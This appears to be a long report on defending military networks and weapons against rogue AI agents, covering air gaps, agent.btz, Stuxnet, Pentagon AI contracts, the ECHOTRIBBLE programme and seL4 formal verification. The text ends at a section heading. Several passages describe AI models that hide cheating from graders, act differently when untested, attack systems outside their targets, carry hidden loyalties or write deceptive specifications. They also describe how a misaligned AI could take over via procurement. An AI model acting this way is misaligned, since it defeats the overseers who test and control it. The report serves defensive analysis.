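An air gap is an older defense than checking every request, and it keeps outsiders from reaching the network at all. Armed forces air-gap some weapons, planning computers and secret networks. An air gap would have stopped the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, but it does not keep out an AI model that the armed forces themselves install on the isolated side. In 2026 the Pentagon made agreements that allow such installations.

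### What still crosses the gap

An air gap prevents an outside attacker from sending commands in, and prevents a malicious program already inside from sending secrets out or fetching new instructions. This makes it especially useful against espionage, which depends on getting the stolen information out.

A completely sealed network would soon be useless. Planners need new maps, weather forecasts and intelligence, and the software needs fixes. Staff bring much of this in on discs and portable drives, and technicians plug in maintenance computers also used elsewhere. Any of these can carry malicious software into the network, and so can an employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed.

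Many secret networks also have controlled transfer points, which pass approved files between networks at different levels of classification. A network with such a connection is not strictly air-gapped, although people often describe it that way. When an analyst moves a satellite picture from an unclassified network to a secret one, software at the transfer point checks that the file type is permitted, scans the file for known malicious code, and may rebuild the picture from scratch to remove anything hidden in it. The software then records the transfer and passes the file on. Some transfer points use a fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. Moving a file from secret to unclassified could leak secrets, so a person usually has to review it.

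Software can rebuild a picture and leave it usable, but a program update has to arrive exactly as the supplier wrote it, so the isolated network has to rely on the supplier's digital signature. The signature proves where the update came from but not that it is harmless. AI models make plain text a risk as well. An ordinary report contains no malicious code for a scanner to find, but a model that reads it may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and nobody has found a complete remedy.

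### The 2008 infection and Stuxnet

In 2008, a program that security companies called agent.btz got into classified US networks. In 2010, William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the program had spread through US Central Command's classified and unclassified networks. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency. According to the Washington Post, the NSA noticed the program in October 2008, when the program tried to contact its makers from inside a classified network. Nobody has shown publicly that it got any secrets out, but the clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned portable drives for more than a year.

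Noah Shachtman reported in Wired in 2010 that some of the people who cleaned up the agent.btz infection doubted that a spy service was responsible. They considered it a variant of a fairly ordinary worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If they were right, it infected some of the world's most closely guarded networks without anyone having targeted them.

Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in June 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so people had to bring the program in. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had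 built Stuxnet and tested it on centrifuges of the same type, though neither government has officially admitted it. In 2019 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Yahoo News reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had gathered information at the site and helped get the program inside.

Stuxnet also spread to roughly 100,000 computers elsewhere but did not sabotage machinery there, because its makers had programmed it to act only on equipment set up like that at Natanz. They needed to know in advance what it would find, since they could not count on correcting it once it was inside.

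People therefore supplied several things in each case. An AI agent coming from outside would still need some of them:

| What the attack needs | Agent.btz | Stuxnet | A rogue AI agent from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way across the gap | Someone plugged in a flash drive | People carried it in | Still needs a person, an update or a file transfer |
| Knowledge of the system inside | Little | Detailed intelligence and tests on real centrifuges | Less than Stuxnet, because an agent can examine what it finds |
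| A link back out | Needed for spying | Not needed for sabotage | Needed if its model runs outside, or if it is after information |
| Computing power inside | Very little | Very little | A great deal, unless its model runs outside |

An agent would save the most effort on learning about its target, because it can read the documents on a machine and work out what the machine does without anyone having to find out beforehand. Finding that out in advance was much of what made Stuxnet expensive. But an agent with a loosely worded goal could also sabotage the wrong sites, because it would lack the exact description of the target that kept Stuxnet from sabotaging other factories.

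Like the two older programs, the agent would need people's help to cross the air gap, but those people need not know they are helping. The person who plugged in the flash drive in 2008 presumably did not know. A rule against portable drives therefore protects about as well against an AI agent as against a worm, if people obey it.

### Running a model behind the gap

Agent.btz and Stuxnet could run on almost any compatible office computer. An AI agent consists of a fairly small program and a large model that makes its decisions. The model usually runs in a data centre, and the program queries it over the internet. An air gap blocks that connection, so an agent behind the gap needs the model there too.

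A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The memory it takes up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have about a trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, such a model takes up:

10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes

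Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte, a millionth of the size of a trillion-parameter model. A good laptop has only 16 or 32 gigabytes of working memory, so running the model at a useful speed requires a server with several specialised processors. A ground station in a trench and a technician's maintenance laptop both lack that hardware.

Smaller open-weight models weaken this protection. One with eight billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs only 4 gigabytes and will run on an ordinary laptop. But models of that size make more mistakes and tend to lose track of long tasks. The July agents got through partly because many copies could keep trying, and a single small model on a slow machine could make far fewer attempts. It would also use so much of the processor that the user might notice, although the operators in GAO's study often attributed odd behaviour to ordinary faults.

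For now, the best reason to expect isolated field equipment to resist a rogue agent from outside is probably that it lacks the computing power to run one. This protection will shrink, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models while armed forces keep the same equipment for decades. It largely disappears on a network with its own AI servers. During the July investigation, Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and a military headquarters with similar equipment could run such a model.

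### Commercial models on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the agreements opened the way for their models to run on classified systems, up to and including top-secret ones. A model installed this way faces none of the difficulties in the table above, because staff bring it across the air gap, provide servers powerful enough to run it, connect it to the data it needs and issue its credentials.

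The Pentagon also wants new models quickly. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first warfighting force". *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for managers of military programmes, lists a 30-day "AI Model Parity requirement" among the memo's terms, which means the armed forces should have the latest models within 30 days of public release. OpenAI knew its own models better than any customer could, but it took about seven weeks, from late May to 20 July, to understand the first signs of trouble.

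Commanders already use such models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Claude helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Removing an AI model from military systems may be harder than installing it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering Claude out of all military systems. The dispute did not end the military's use of the company's models. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA,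 which is part of the Pentagon, had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April. Just Security cites reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive hacking.

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can act without people as well as mislead them. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, has been building agents since it set up Task Force Lexington in April. DefenseScoop reported that some are meant to hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's network and that others have already done red-team testing. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

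A separate Army effort, Project Griffin, would let agents read the feeds from network sensors and act against intruders automatically. An official named Sok worried about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that an enemy could attack, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). The Army also asked companies for a related tool, IRON, and required that it keep a complete record of its actions. The NGC2 prototype lacked such a log, which would help only if someone reviewed it.

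### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command also wants agents that attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents about a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an enemy's computer systems by themselves, looking for targets to "neutralize". According to a question-and-answer document for companies, the programme was mainly for offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling or deleting it.

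Some of the US Army's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE are public. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes slides with an example in which the software starts from a single laptop, searches the surrounding network for more machines and produces a version of itself to suit each one. According to an event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in air-gapped systems, among others. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and on 8 October the Army and its partner picked one without naming the bidder. According to the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work, but there was still no contract in October, so the prototype is probably late.

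The mention of air-gapped systems suggests that Army officials think an agent can operate using only the computers inside them, or soon will be able to. This is only a requirement, though, and nobody has publicly demonstrated an agent that meets it.

ECHOTRIBBLE would have a similar purpose to Stuxnet, but Stuxnet's makers specified exactly which equipment it should sabotage. The Army's agent would have to recognise its targets itself, in networks its makers have never seen. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning who founded a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He pointed to cases in which AI agents had knowingly attacked systems that were not their targets, as the July agents did.

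Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October that the command is constantly refining how people oversee AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) noted that the command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would keep ECHOTRIBBLE from causing accidental damage. Just Security, writing about hacking agents that private companies might run for the government, proposed testing them first on realistic practice networks cut off from real ones. This is sensible, but OpenAI's July test was also supposed to be isolated.

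### Access through procurement

In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Khursheed and Turner argued more generally that a misaligned AI would not need to break into the military if procurement gave it access. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers and users intended. On this view, an air gap would not keep such an AI out, because the armed forces would have bought and approved it themselves.

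To cause serious harm, a model with the wrong goals would have to pass the buyer's tests, behave well enough in service to earn wider permissions, and then control an important system. The argument that a model could do this is stronger for some steps than for others.

It seems quite possible that a rogue model would pass the tests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, explains why the military's experience with faulty software is only partly useful here. In 1991 a timing error made a Patriot missile battery miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft. Accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace the rules that programmers wrote. Current AI models are neural networks, which acquire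 their behaviour in training instead of following a list of written rules, so testers mostly have to infer what a model will do from what it has done.

If a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, a good test result is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in use. The July agents are only limited evidence for this concern, because they hid their cheating from automated graders but mostly not from people.

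The Army is already discussing wider permissions for AI agents. It wants Project Griffin's agents to respond to intruders "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", an official named Pugh told AFCEA, an association for military communications. After a war game with executives from 14 technology firms, the Army began considering a "risk continuum" that would allow agents more freedom in wartime, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. But a model's good behaviour in peacetime is weak evidence of how it will behave in a war, when its tasks, its permissions and the information it receives may all change at once.

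In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) draws on his time as a company commander responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones, vehicles and small arms. AI agents could disable virtually none of it, he writes, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid. People fly or drive most military equipment, guard it and keep it offline. Most drones described as AI-enabled still have pilots and use narrow AI, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Armed forces also replace old equipment very slowly; the Pentagon's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

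This convincingly answers the claim Steckler set out to rebut, that a rogue AI could soon seize an army's weapons and use them to overthrow a government. It is less convincing for command networks, because installing a model on a server takes only weeks. Claude was helping to choose targets in a war long before anyone had replaced the bombers. An AI that cannot start a helicopter may still influence where its crew flies. Steckler regards poorly controlled AI in military settings as a "clear, present" danger on a large scale, though well short of a takeover.

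He also notes that an AI would take over only if it had that goal. The July agents showed no sign of it. Anyone who finds Khursheed and Turner's most extreme outcome implausible can still accept that procurement gives an AI access no intruder would get, and that a model pursuing a narrow goal in the wrong way could do serious damage with that access.

### Hacked models and hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use very capable AI to seize power. The group could hack the AI systems and robots that a state's armed forces already use. Someone at the developer could also build a "secret loyalty" into a model, so that it obeys the law and its official users until it is time to serve someone else.

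A secret loyalty in an AI model resembles the Soviet device in the embassy's typewriters, except that a model helps make its successors. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, and eventually a model with the same loyalty ends up in military robots. Researchers have trained experimental models to hide a goal until a signal appears, which shows that secret loyalties are possible in principle. Forethought adds that a coup may need only a small part of the armed forces, because in the past a few battalions have been enough when nobody else intervened.

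An AI with a secret loyalty serves a person, so it is a rogue AI agent in the strict sense only if that person had no right to give it orders. Defenders may find it hard to distinguish from a model that picked up a goal by accident, because both have valid credentials and have passed their tests. A person with a plan can still be deterred, but possibly nobody knows that the accidental goal exists.

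Forethought's scenarios depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and on armed forces that have handed over many soldiers' jobs, which military organisations are some way from doing. A later Forethought article, *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), explains why the danger would begin to grow earlier. Soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense, carry it out slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Replacing a soldier with an obedient machine removes one such check. When one crewed aircraft leads a group of autonomous drones, for example, there are no human wingmen who might refuse an order. If machines filled every post below the commander, a single hack or misaligned system at the top could redirect the whole force.

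Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from the control of nuclear weapons. Authentication ensures that a force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one compromised system can reach. The third safeguard checks the order itself, for instance by requiring two people to agree to it or by having systems further down refuse illegal commands. Commanders have good reason to want authentication and containment, which protect their control, but less reason to want a check on their own orders, and Torges expects them to resist it. This check is important when an AI legitimately holds a post in the chain of command, because its orders will be authentic.

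### Separate systems and narrow permissions

Armed forces can substantially limit the damage an installed model might do by letting it read intelligence but not change it, keeping it away from any system that releases weapons, and running models for different jobs on different networks. An air gap also helps because it contains a misbehaving model as well as keeping intruders out. For example, a model on an isolated planning network cannot search outside sites such as Hugging Face for answers.

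Separation protects best when the systems really are different. Suppose, to invent a figure, that any one AI system has a 5 per cent chance of going badly wrong during a war. If one system serves the entire force, that is also the chance of losing everything. If three unrelated systems each serve a third of it, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

If three different AI systems each have an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Compared with relying on one system, the armed forces would have more small disasters but far fewer total ones, which is usually a good trade-off. If all three systems are copies of the same model, they will probably share the same flaw, and the risk of losing everything rises back towards 5 per cent. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several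 providers. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies make that possible, although it could still use one model for most jobs.

NGC2 is meant to provide shared data, but narrow permissions and separate networks limit that sharing. Staff will therefore often have good reasons to ask for exceptions, and each exception expands the data and systems a misaligned model could reach.

### A person to approve each decision

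Military officials usually answer that a person makes the important decisions. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working without rest would have 86 seconds per target. With ten reviewers always on duty, each target would get just over 14 minutes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation fears that approving a thousand targets a day turns into rubber-stamping, but a headquarters can at least fix the shortage of time by assigning more people.

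Adding human reviewers will not help if they all depend on the model for their information. If the model picked the target, chose the pictures and wrote the summary, ten reviewers can all make the same mistake. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from IAPS, the think tank behind the HACCA report, warns that bad recommendations can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human formally remains in control.

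Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that people who call for a human in the loop probably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that his computerised warning system's alert of an American missile launch was false, and decided not to report a launch. He had reasons for doubt that did not come from the computer, including his belief that a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. A person reviewing AI-selected targets also needs evidence that does not come from the AI, such as the original drone video, delivered by a route the model cannot alter.

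### The cost of doing without

Refusing these tools would also put lives at risk. Army cyber defenders collect more data about their networks than they can read. In *Speed as a Weapon*, an article from the military's news service, DVIDS, Captain Ryan Brown of Army Cyber Command says an AI system called NimbusAI now shows soldiers threats they used to have to search for. Hugging Face's use of AI to sort through its records in July supports his account. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the White House committed in March 2026 to using AI agents for both "network defense and disruption". If enemies attack with AI, they may take over a network defended only by people long before any model on that network goes rogue.

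This is a strong argument for models that read logs, translate documents or suggest repairs, since the benefit is immediate and a person can check most of the results. It is much weaker for ECHOTRIBBLE, where the Army wants the power to delete things with as little oversight as possible. A mistake there would happen on someone else's network, and the owner might take it for a deliberate attack.

SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, says that design choices about how armed forces can use AI are often made during procurement, before any soldier uses the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require AI systems to demonstrate robustness, human oversight and other qualities before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to come with a document listing their known failures. This rule would give buyers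 a reason to ask suppliers difficult questions before committing to a purchase. It would have to rely mainly on tests, because engineers cannot yet read a neural network's goals from its weights as they can trace the rules in conventional software.

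## The DARPA helicopter drone with mathematically proved software

For conventional software, formal verification is a stronger method than testing. Engineers write down precisely what a program should do and then prove that it does so, while a computer checks every step of the proof. The best-known military trial of this method was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from about 2012 to 2017. At the start, a red team took control of both of the program's drones. By the end, it could not reach the flight controls of either, even when DARPA let it start inside the drones' systems.

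### Six weeks at a time

Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reported that the drone project cost US$18 million over four and a half years. Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins worked with the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and NICTA, an Australian research group. The researchers developed their methods on a small open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot-long helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots.

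*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which attackers know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but have no physical access to it. The program concentrated on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once. This model fits a rogue AI agent well, since an agent can run in many copies but cannot physically reach an aircraft.

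The red team first attacked the unmodified drones. It took over the quadcopter in flight and broke into the Little Bird within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that Boeing's engineers had been confident their helicopter was immune. The weapon managers GAO interviewed had shown similar confidence. The researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases, and the red team attacked again after each.

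| Test | What the red team had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work began | Six weeks, all documents and source code | It took control of both drones |
| After Phase 1 | The same, against the rebuilt quadcopter | It found no way in |
| After Phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights over the camera software on board | It wrecked the camera software but reached nothing else |
| Phase 3 | An infected USB stick and malicious camera software on the Little Bird | Some subsystems failed; the flight was unaffected |

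The testers also sat in on design meetings, an advantage few real attackers have. In the Phase 2 test, they could run any program they liked in their part of the drone's computer from the start. A rogue AI model installed on a drone would begin with much the same access.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by members of the seL4 team, describes the best-known flight, in February 2017. The Little Bird flew a planned course near Mesa, Arizona, while malicious software attacked its mission computer, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. In an earlier flight, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. DARPA describes a similar test with two test pilots aboard, while the article mentions one safety pilot.

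The red team described the vehicles in its final report as "resilient against most forms of attack" and found no exploitable flaw in the parts that the researchers had rebuilt. In 2021 DARPA offered the quadcopter to hackers at the DEF CON conference under the slogan "steal this drone", but none of them succeeded, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026).

### From specification to machine code

Both drones' mission computers ran seL4, a kernel that NICTA had developed. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory and hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole computer. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while seL4 has about 10,000, because its designers moved everything they could, including file storage and device drivers, into separate programs outside the kernel.

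The team wrote a specification, which sets out in formal logic what the kernel may do in response to any request. It then proved that the kernel's code, written in the language C, never does anything else. Other tools showed that the machine code, which the processor actually runs, matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the program that translated it. Finally, the team proved that nothing the specification allows would let one program change another's data without permission. If B stands for the set of all possible behaviours, the argument is a chain:

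B(machine code) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification) ⊆ B(no unauthorised changes)

The symbol ⊆ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left. So anything the processor does while running the kernel is in the last set, provided the assumptions behind each link hold. The team proved separately that programs cannot read each other's data without permission.

Testing cannot establish this much. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. A proof covers every input at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for every pair of numbers without trying any.

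The kernel enforces permissions with tokens called capabilities. Each capability identifies an object, such as a block of memory, and specifies what a program holding the capability may do with that object. A program without the right capability cannot use the object. Engineers divide the computer into partitions by deciding before the flight which capabilities each part of the software gets.

On the Little Bird, the camera software ran in its own partition on ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to have flaws. It could send messages to the mission software, which checked them, but it had no capability to access that software's memory. From the camera partition, the red team could therefore ruin the pictures or send false data but do nothing else, however skilled it was.

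The partitions also save labour, because proving software correct takes so much work. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving the proof tools. The original proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines.

Larger programs are disproportionately harder. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. The Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines, about ten times as many as the kernel code in the first proof. If its specification were also ten times as long, proving it in one piece would take roughly:

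11 × 10² = 1,100 person-years

Splitting it into ten independent pieces, each as hard as the kernel, would reduce the effort to 110 person-years, though real pieces are never fully independent. The HACMS engineers avoided most of this work by leaving the camera software unproved, which they could do because a proved kernel kept the partitions apart.

### An attacker who never gives up

The proof covers every program that could run in the camera partition, whether an amateur, a foreign spy service or a thousand cooperating AI agents wrote it. More skill or time does not help an attacker, because no input can violate a property that has been proved.

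The part that the proof covers therefore does not depend on four of the five assumptions behind older military defences. The kernel keeps partitions apart even if skilled attackers are numerous, work at machine speed, cannot be deterred and start inside the drone.

The HACMS design relied on the remaining assumption, that a credential stands for a known person. Cofer and colleagues "must assume that all commands sent by an authorized user are legitimate", including an order to crash. They saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker took over an authorised user's identity. An AI agent that controlled the ground station could therefore crash the drone even if its software were perfectly verified.

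Compiler testing provides some evidence of how proved software holds up against sustained automated probing. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, built a tool that tests compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, by feeding them randomly generated programs. By 2011 it had found 325 bugs in various C compilers. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, but these were in an unproved part and in its description of the hardware. In about six years of processor time, the tool found no bugs in the proved middle of CompCert of the kind it had found in the same part of every other compiler. Random testing is far cruder than an AI agent, but the bugs it found in CompCert were outside the proof, as the theory predicts.

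The seL4 (2026) release notes of 22 July list a fix for a potential crash on some older Arm processors. The fault involved the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, and the proofs assume that the cache is handled correctly.

DARPA sometimes claims more than this, as in its 2025 account, which states that proving what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it". *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more careful and explains that the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. Some components had only a guarantee against memory errors, and the network component was ordinary C code. The mission computer protected the Little Bird's flight computer, which ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like the kernel's. For these parts, the evidence of security is the red team's failure,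 which is weaker evidence against an attacker with unlimited time.

### Outside the proof

Attackers who cannot break seL4's proofs will look for weaknesses in what the proofs assume. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, another 1,200 lines that run at start-up, and devices that write to memory without going through the processor. The hardware must also work as its designers describe. A remote agent cannot physically tamper with a chip, but Heiser notes that heavy use alone can make some memory misbehave. The proofs do not cover timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes, or systems that use more than one processor core.

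A specification can be wrong too. If engineers prove that a drone will never stray more than five kilometres from its launch point but forget to limit its height, the software could fly it into the path of an airliner without violating the specification. No proof can show that a specification includes everything people wanted, because a proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down formally. An AI agent with time to read the specification could look for such omissions as patiently as for bugs.

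HACMS researchers built a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. It would limit what an agent with stolen keys could do, as long as the agent could not move the boundary. But if someone feeds the drone a false position, as the Texas researchers did in 2012, even a flawless geofence will keep it inside the wrong area.

The researchers also proved that the quadcopter would act on every valid command it received, but that guarantee does not cover commands lost to jamming.

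Most of the software around a drone has not been mathematically proved, including the software on planning computers, maintenance laptops and usually the ground station. AI has made that software riskier. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old.

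Machine-learned components pose a more basic difficulty because a proof of correctness needs a complete logical description of what the software should do. Engineers can specify that a message must carry a valid tag, but nobody can write such a description of what an ambulance looks like in a camera image, so an image-recognition model can't be proved to identify one correctly. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) wrote in *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* that, as of September 2025, DARPA was still exploring how to secure such systems. One of its programs, SAFRON, seeks ways to make robots that run on large AI models follow their operators' directions.

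A partition can still limit what such a model can access. If an AI model on a drone only needs pictures, engineers can confine it as they confined the Little Bird's camera, so that it cannot alter the navigation software or read the cryptographic keys, whatever its goals are. This is probably HACMS's most useful contribution to defending against rogue AI, because the guarantee does not depend on understanding the model.

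A partition, like zero trust, cannot stop a model from causing harm through actions it is allowed to take. If the model's job is to identify targets, the receiving software can check whether the coordinates lie inside the mission area, but not whether the vehicle there is a tank.

### Why so few weapons have it

HACMS succeeded almost a decade ago, and Congress later ordered the Pentagon to study its methods. But Mills and colleagues describe the Army's and DARPA's successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

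One reason is a shortage of experts in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Another is that seL4 is hard to build on, because it comes with no file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language" of operating systems and writes that most successful deployments relied on close help from its creators or on several graduates of his university.

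Buyers and regulators have also been slow. A panel description for the seL4 summit (2026) sets out a deadlock: companies will not invest in mature tools without a market, the market will not grow until authorities require the method, and authorities will not require an immature method. Software makers have also rarely had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, so they have little reason to spend years on a proof.

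Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to prove existing code correct, because developers can make choices that simplify the proof only while they are still writing the code. Armed forces mostly have existing code, which adds to the problem. They can put it in a partition, as Boeing did, but someone still has to decide how to divide it up and then test the aircraft again.

The method has spread more widely outside weapons. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, and Heiser reports deployments in unnamed national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with the kernel for ten years. Carmakers can spread the cost of a verified system over many thousands of vehicles, which is harder to do with a fleet of a few hundred military aircraft.

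DARPA is now addressing this problem with demonstrations on equipment already in service. The Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, the larger of the two drones flown from Creech, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). The project should last about 24 months from mid-2025, and MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DoD Cybersecurity* says that a red team will attack the aircraft's software after the retrofit. The tools are meant for old source code, the case Fisher and colleagues warned about, so the result will be informative. However, the Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and organisational obstacles, so success might not carry over to a more difficult aircraft.

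Another DARPA program, PROVERS, tries to make the tools usable by ordinary engineers. In one of its projects, Collins Aerospace ran its unmodified software for groups of drones on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission, according to INSPECTA's *MISSION SYSTEM DEMO ON SEL4*. This gives the software a secure container but does not prove the software itself correct. In May 2026, DARPA asked industry how to match the level of proof to a mission's needs and budget (*Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods*, 2026).

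Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. That seems optimistic for the weapons GAO examined, because testers often got in through default passwords or known flaws that nobody had fixed, and a verified kernel would still admit anyone with the right password.

### Proofs written by AI

Labour was the greatest obstacle to formal verification, and AI is now removing much of it. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seL4's proofs to train a model small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. They then tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had held back, and it proved 51.67 per cent of them. The best earlier result, on a different selection of seL4 theorems, was 27.06 per cent. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling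 Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which conventional tools repair a language model's faulty proof steps. This approach has reached 77.6 per cent on a seL4 benchmark.

These tests are easier than verifying a new kernel, because people had already worked out the specification, split the argument into theorems and confirmed that each theorem was true. The model only had to write the proofs, and it was given the relevant definitions.

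Larger models now do much more of the job. The developers of F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, report in *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* that since late 2025 agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of code and proofs. Kaliszyk (2026), in *Formal Proof with AI*, used two commercial models to turn part of a topology textbook into 78,277 lines for Isabelle, the proof checker that seL4 uses, in 19 active days. At the pace of the original seL4 proof, about 18,000 lines per person-year, that would have taken one person more than four years. The comparison is rough, since textbook mathematics differs from software and AI-written proofs may be longer than necessary.

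The closest evidence on security software comes from a July 2026 paper by Tobias Philipp. Under his supervision, a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including cryptography and secure network protocols, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than proving the code by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

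Proofs have become much cheaper to write, but the total cost of a verified weapon has probably fallen much less, because people still have to decide what the software should do, check the hardware, divide up old code and satisfy the officials who certify aircraft. Until the Reaper project reports its costs, there is little public evidence on how much a military program would save.

Letting an AI write the proofs is less risky than it sounds, because a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it. People can also confirm that the proof has no gaps marked to be filled in later. Even a model with hidden goals could not get a false theorem past a sound checker. It could, however, write a specification that does not cover behaviour that serves those goals, and then supply a valid proof. A specification is usually much shorter than its proof, so a person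 can read it. For a weapon, someone who does not rely on the same AI should do so.

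## Rules and proposals for switching weapons off

Proofs and tests are meant to keep a weapon from misbehaving, but armed forces also need a way to stop one that already is. A kill switch stops or disables a system without relying on its cooperation. The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons set a looser requirement than this.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

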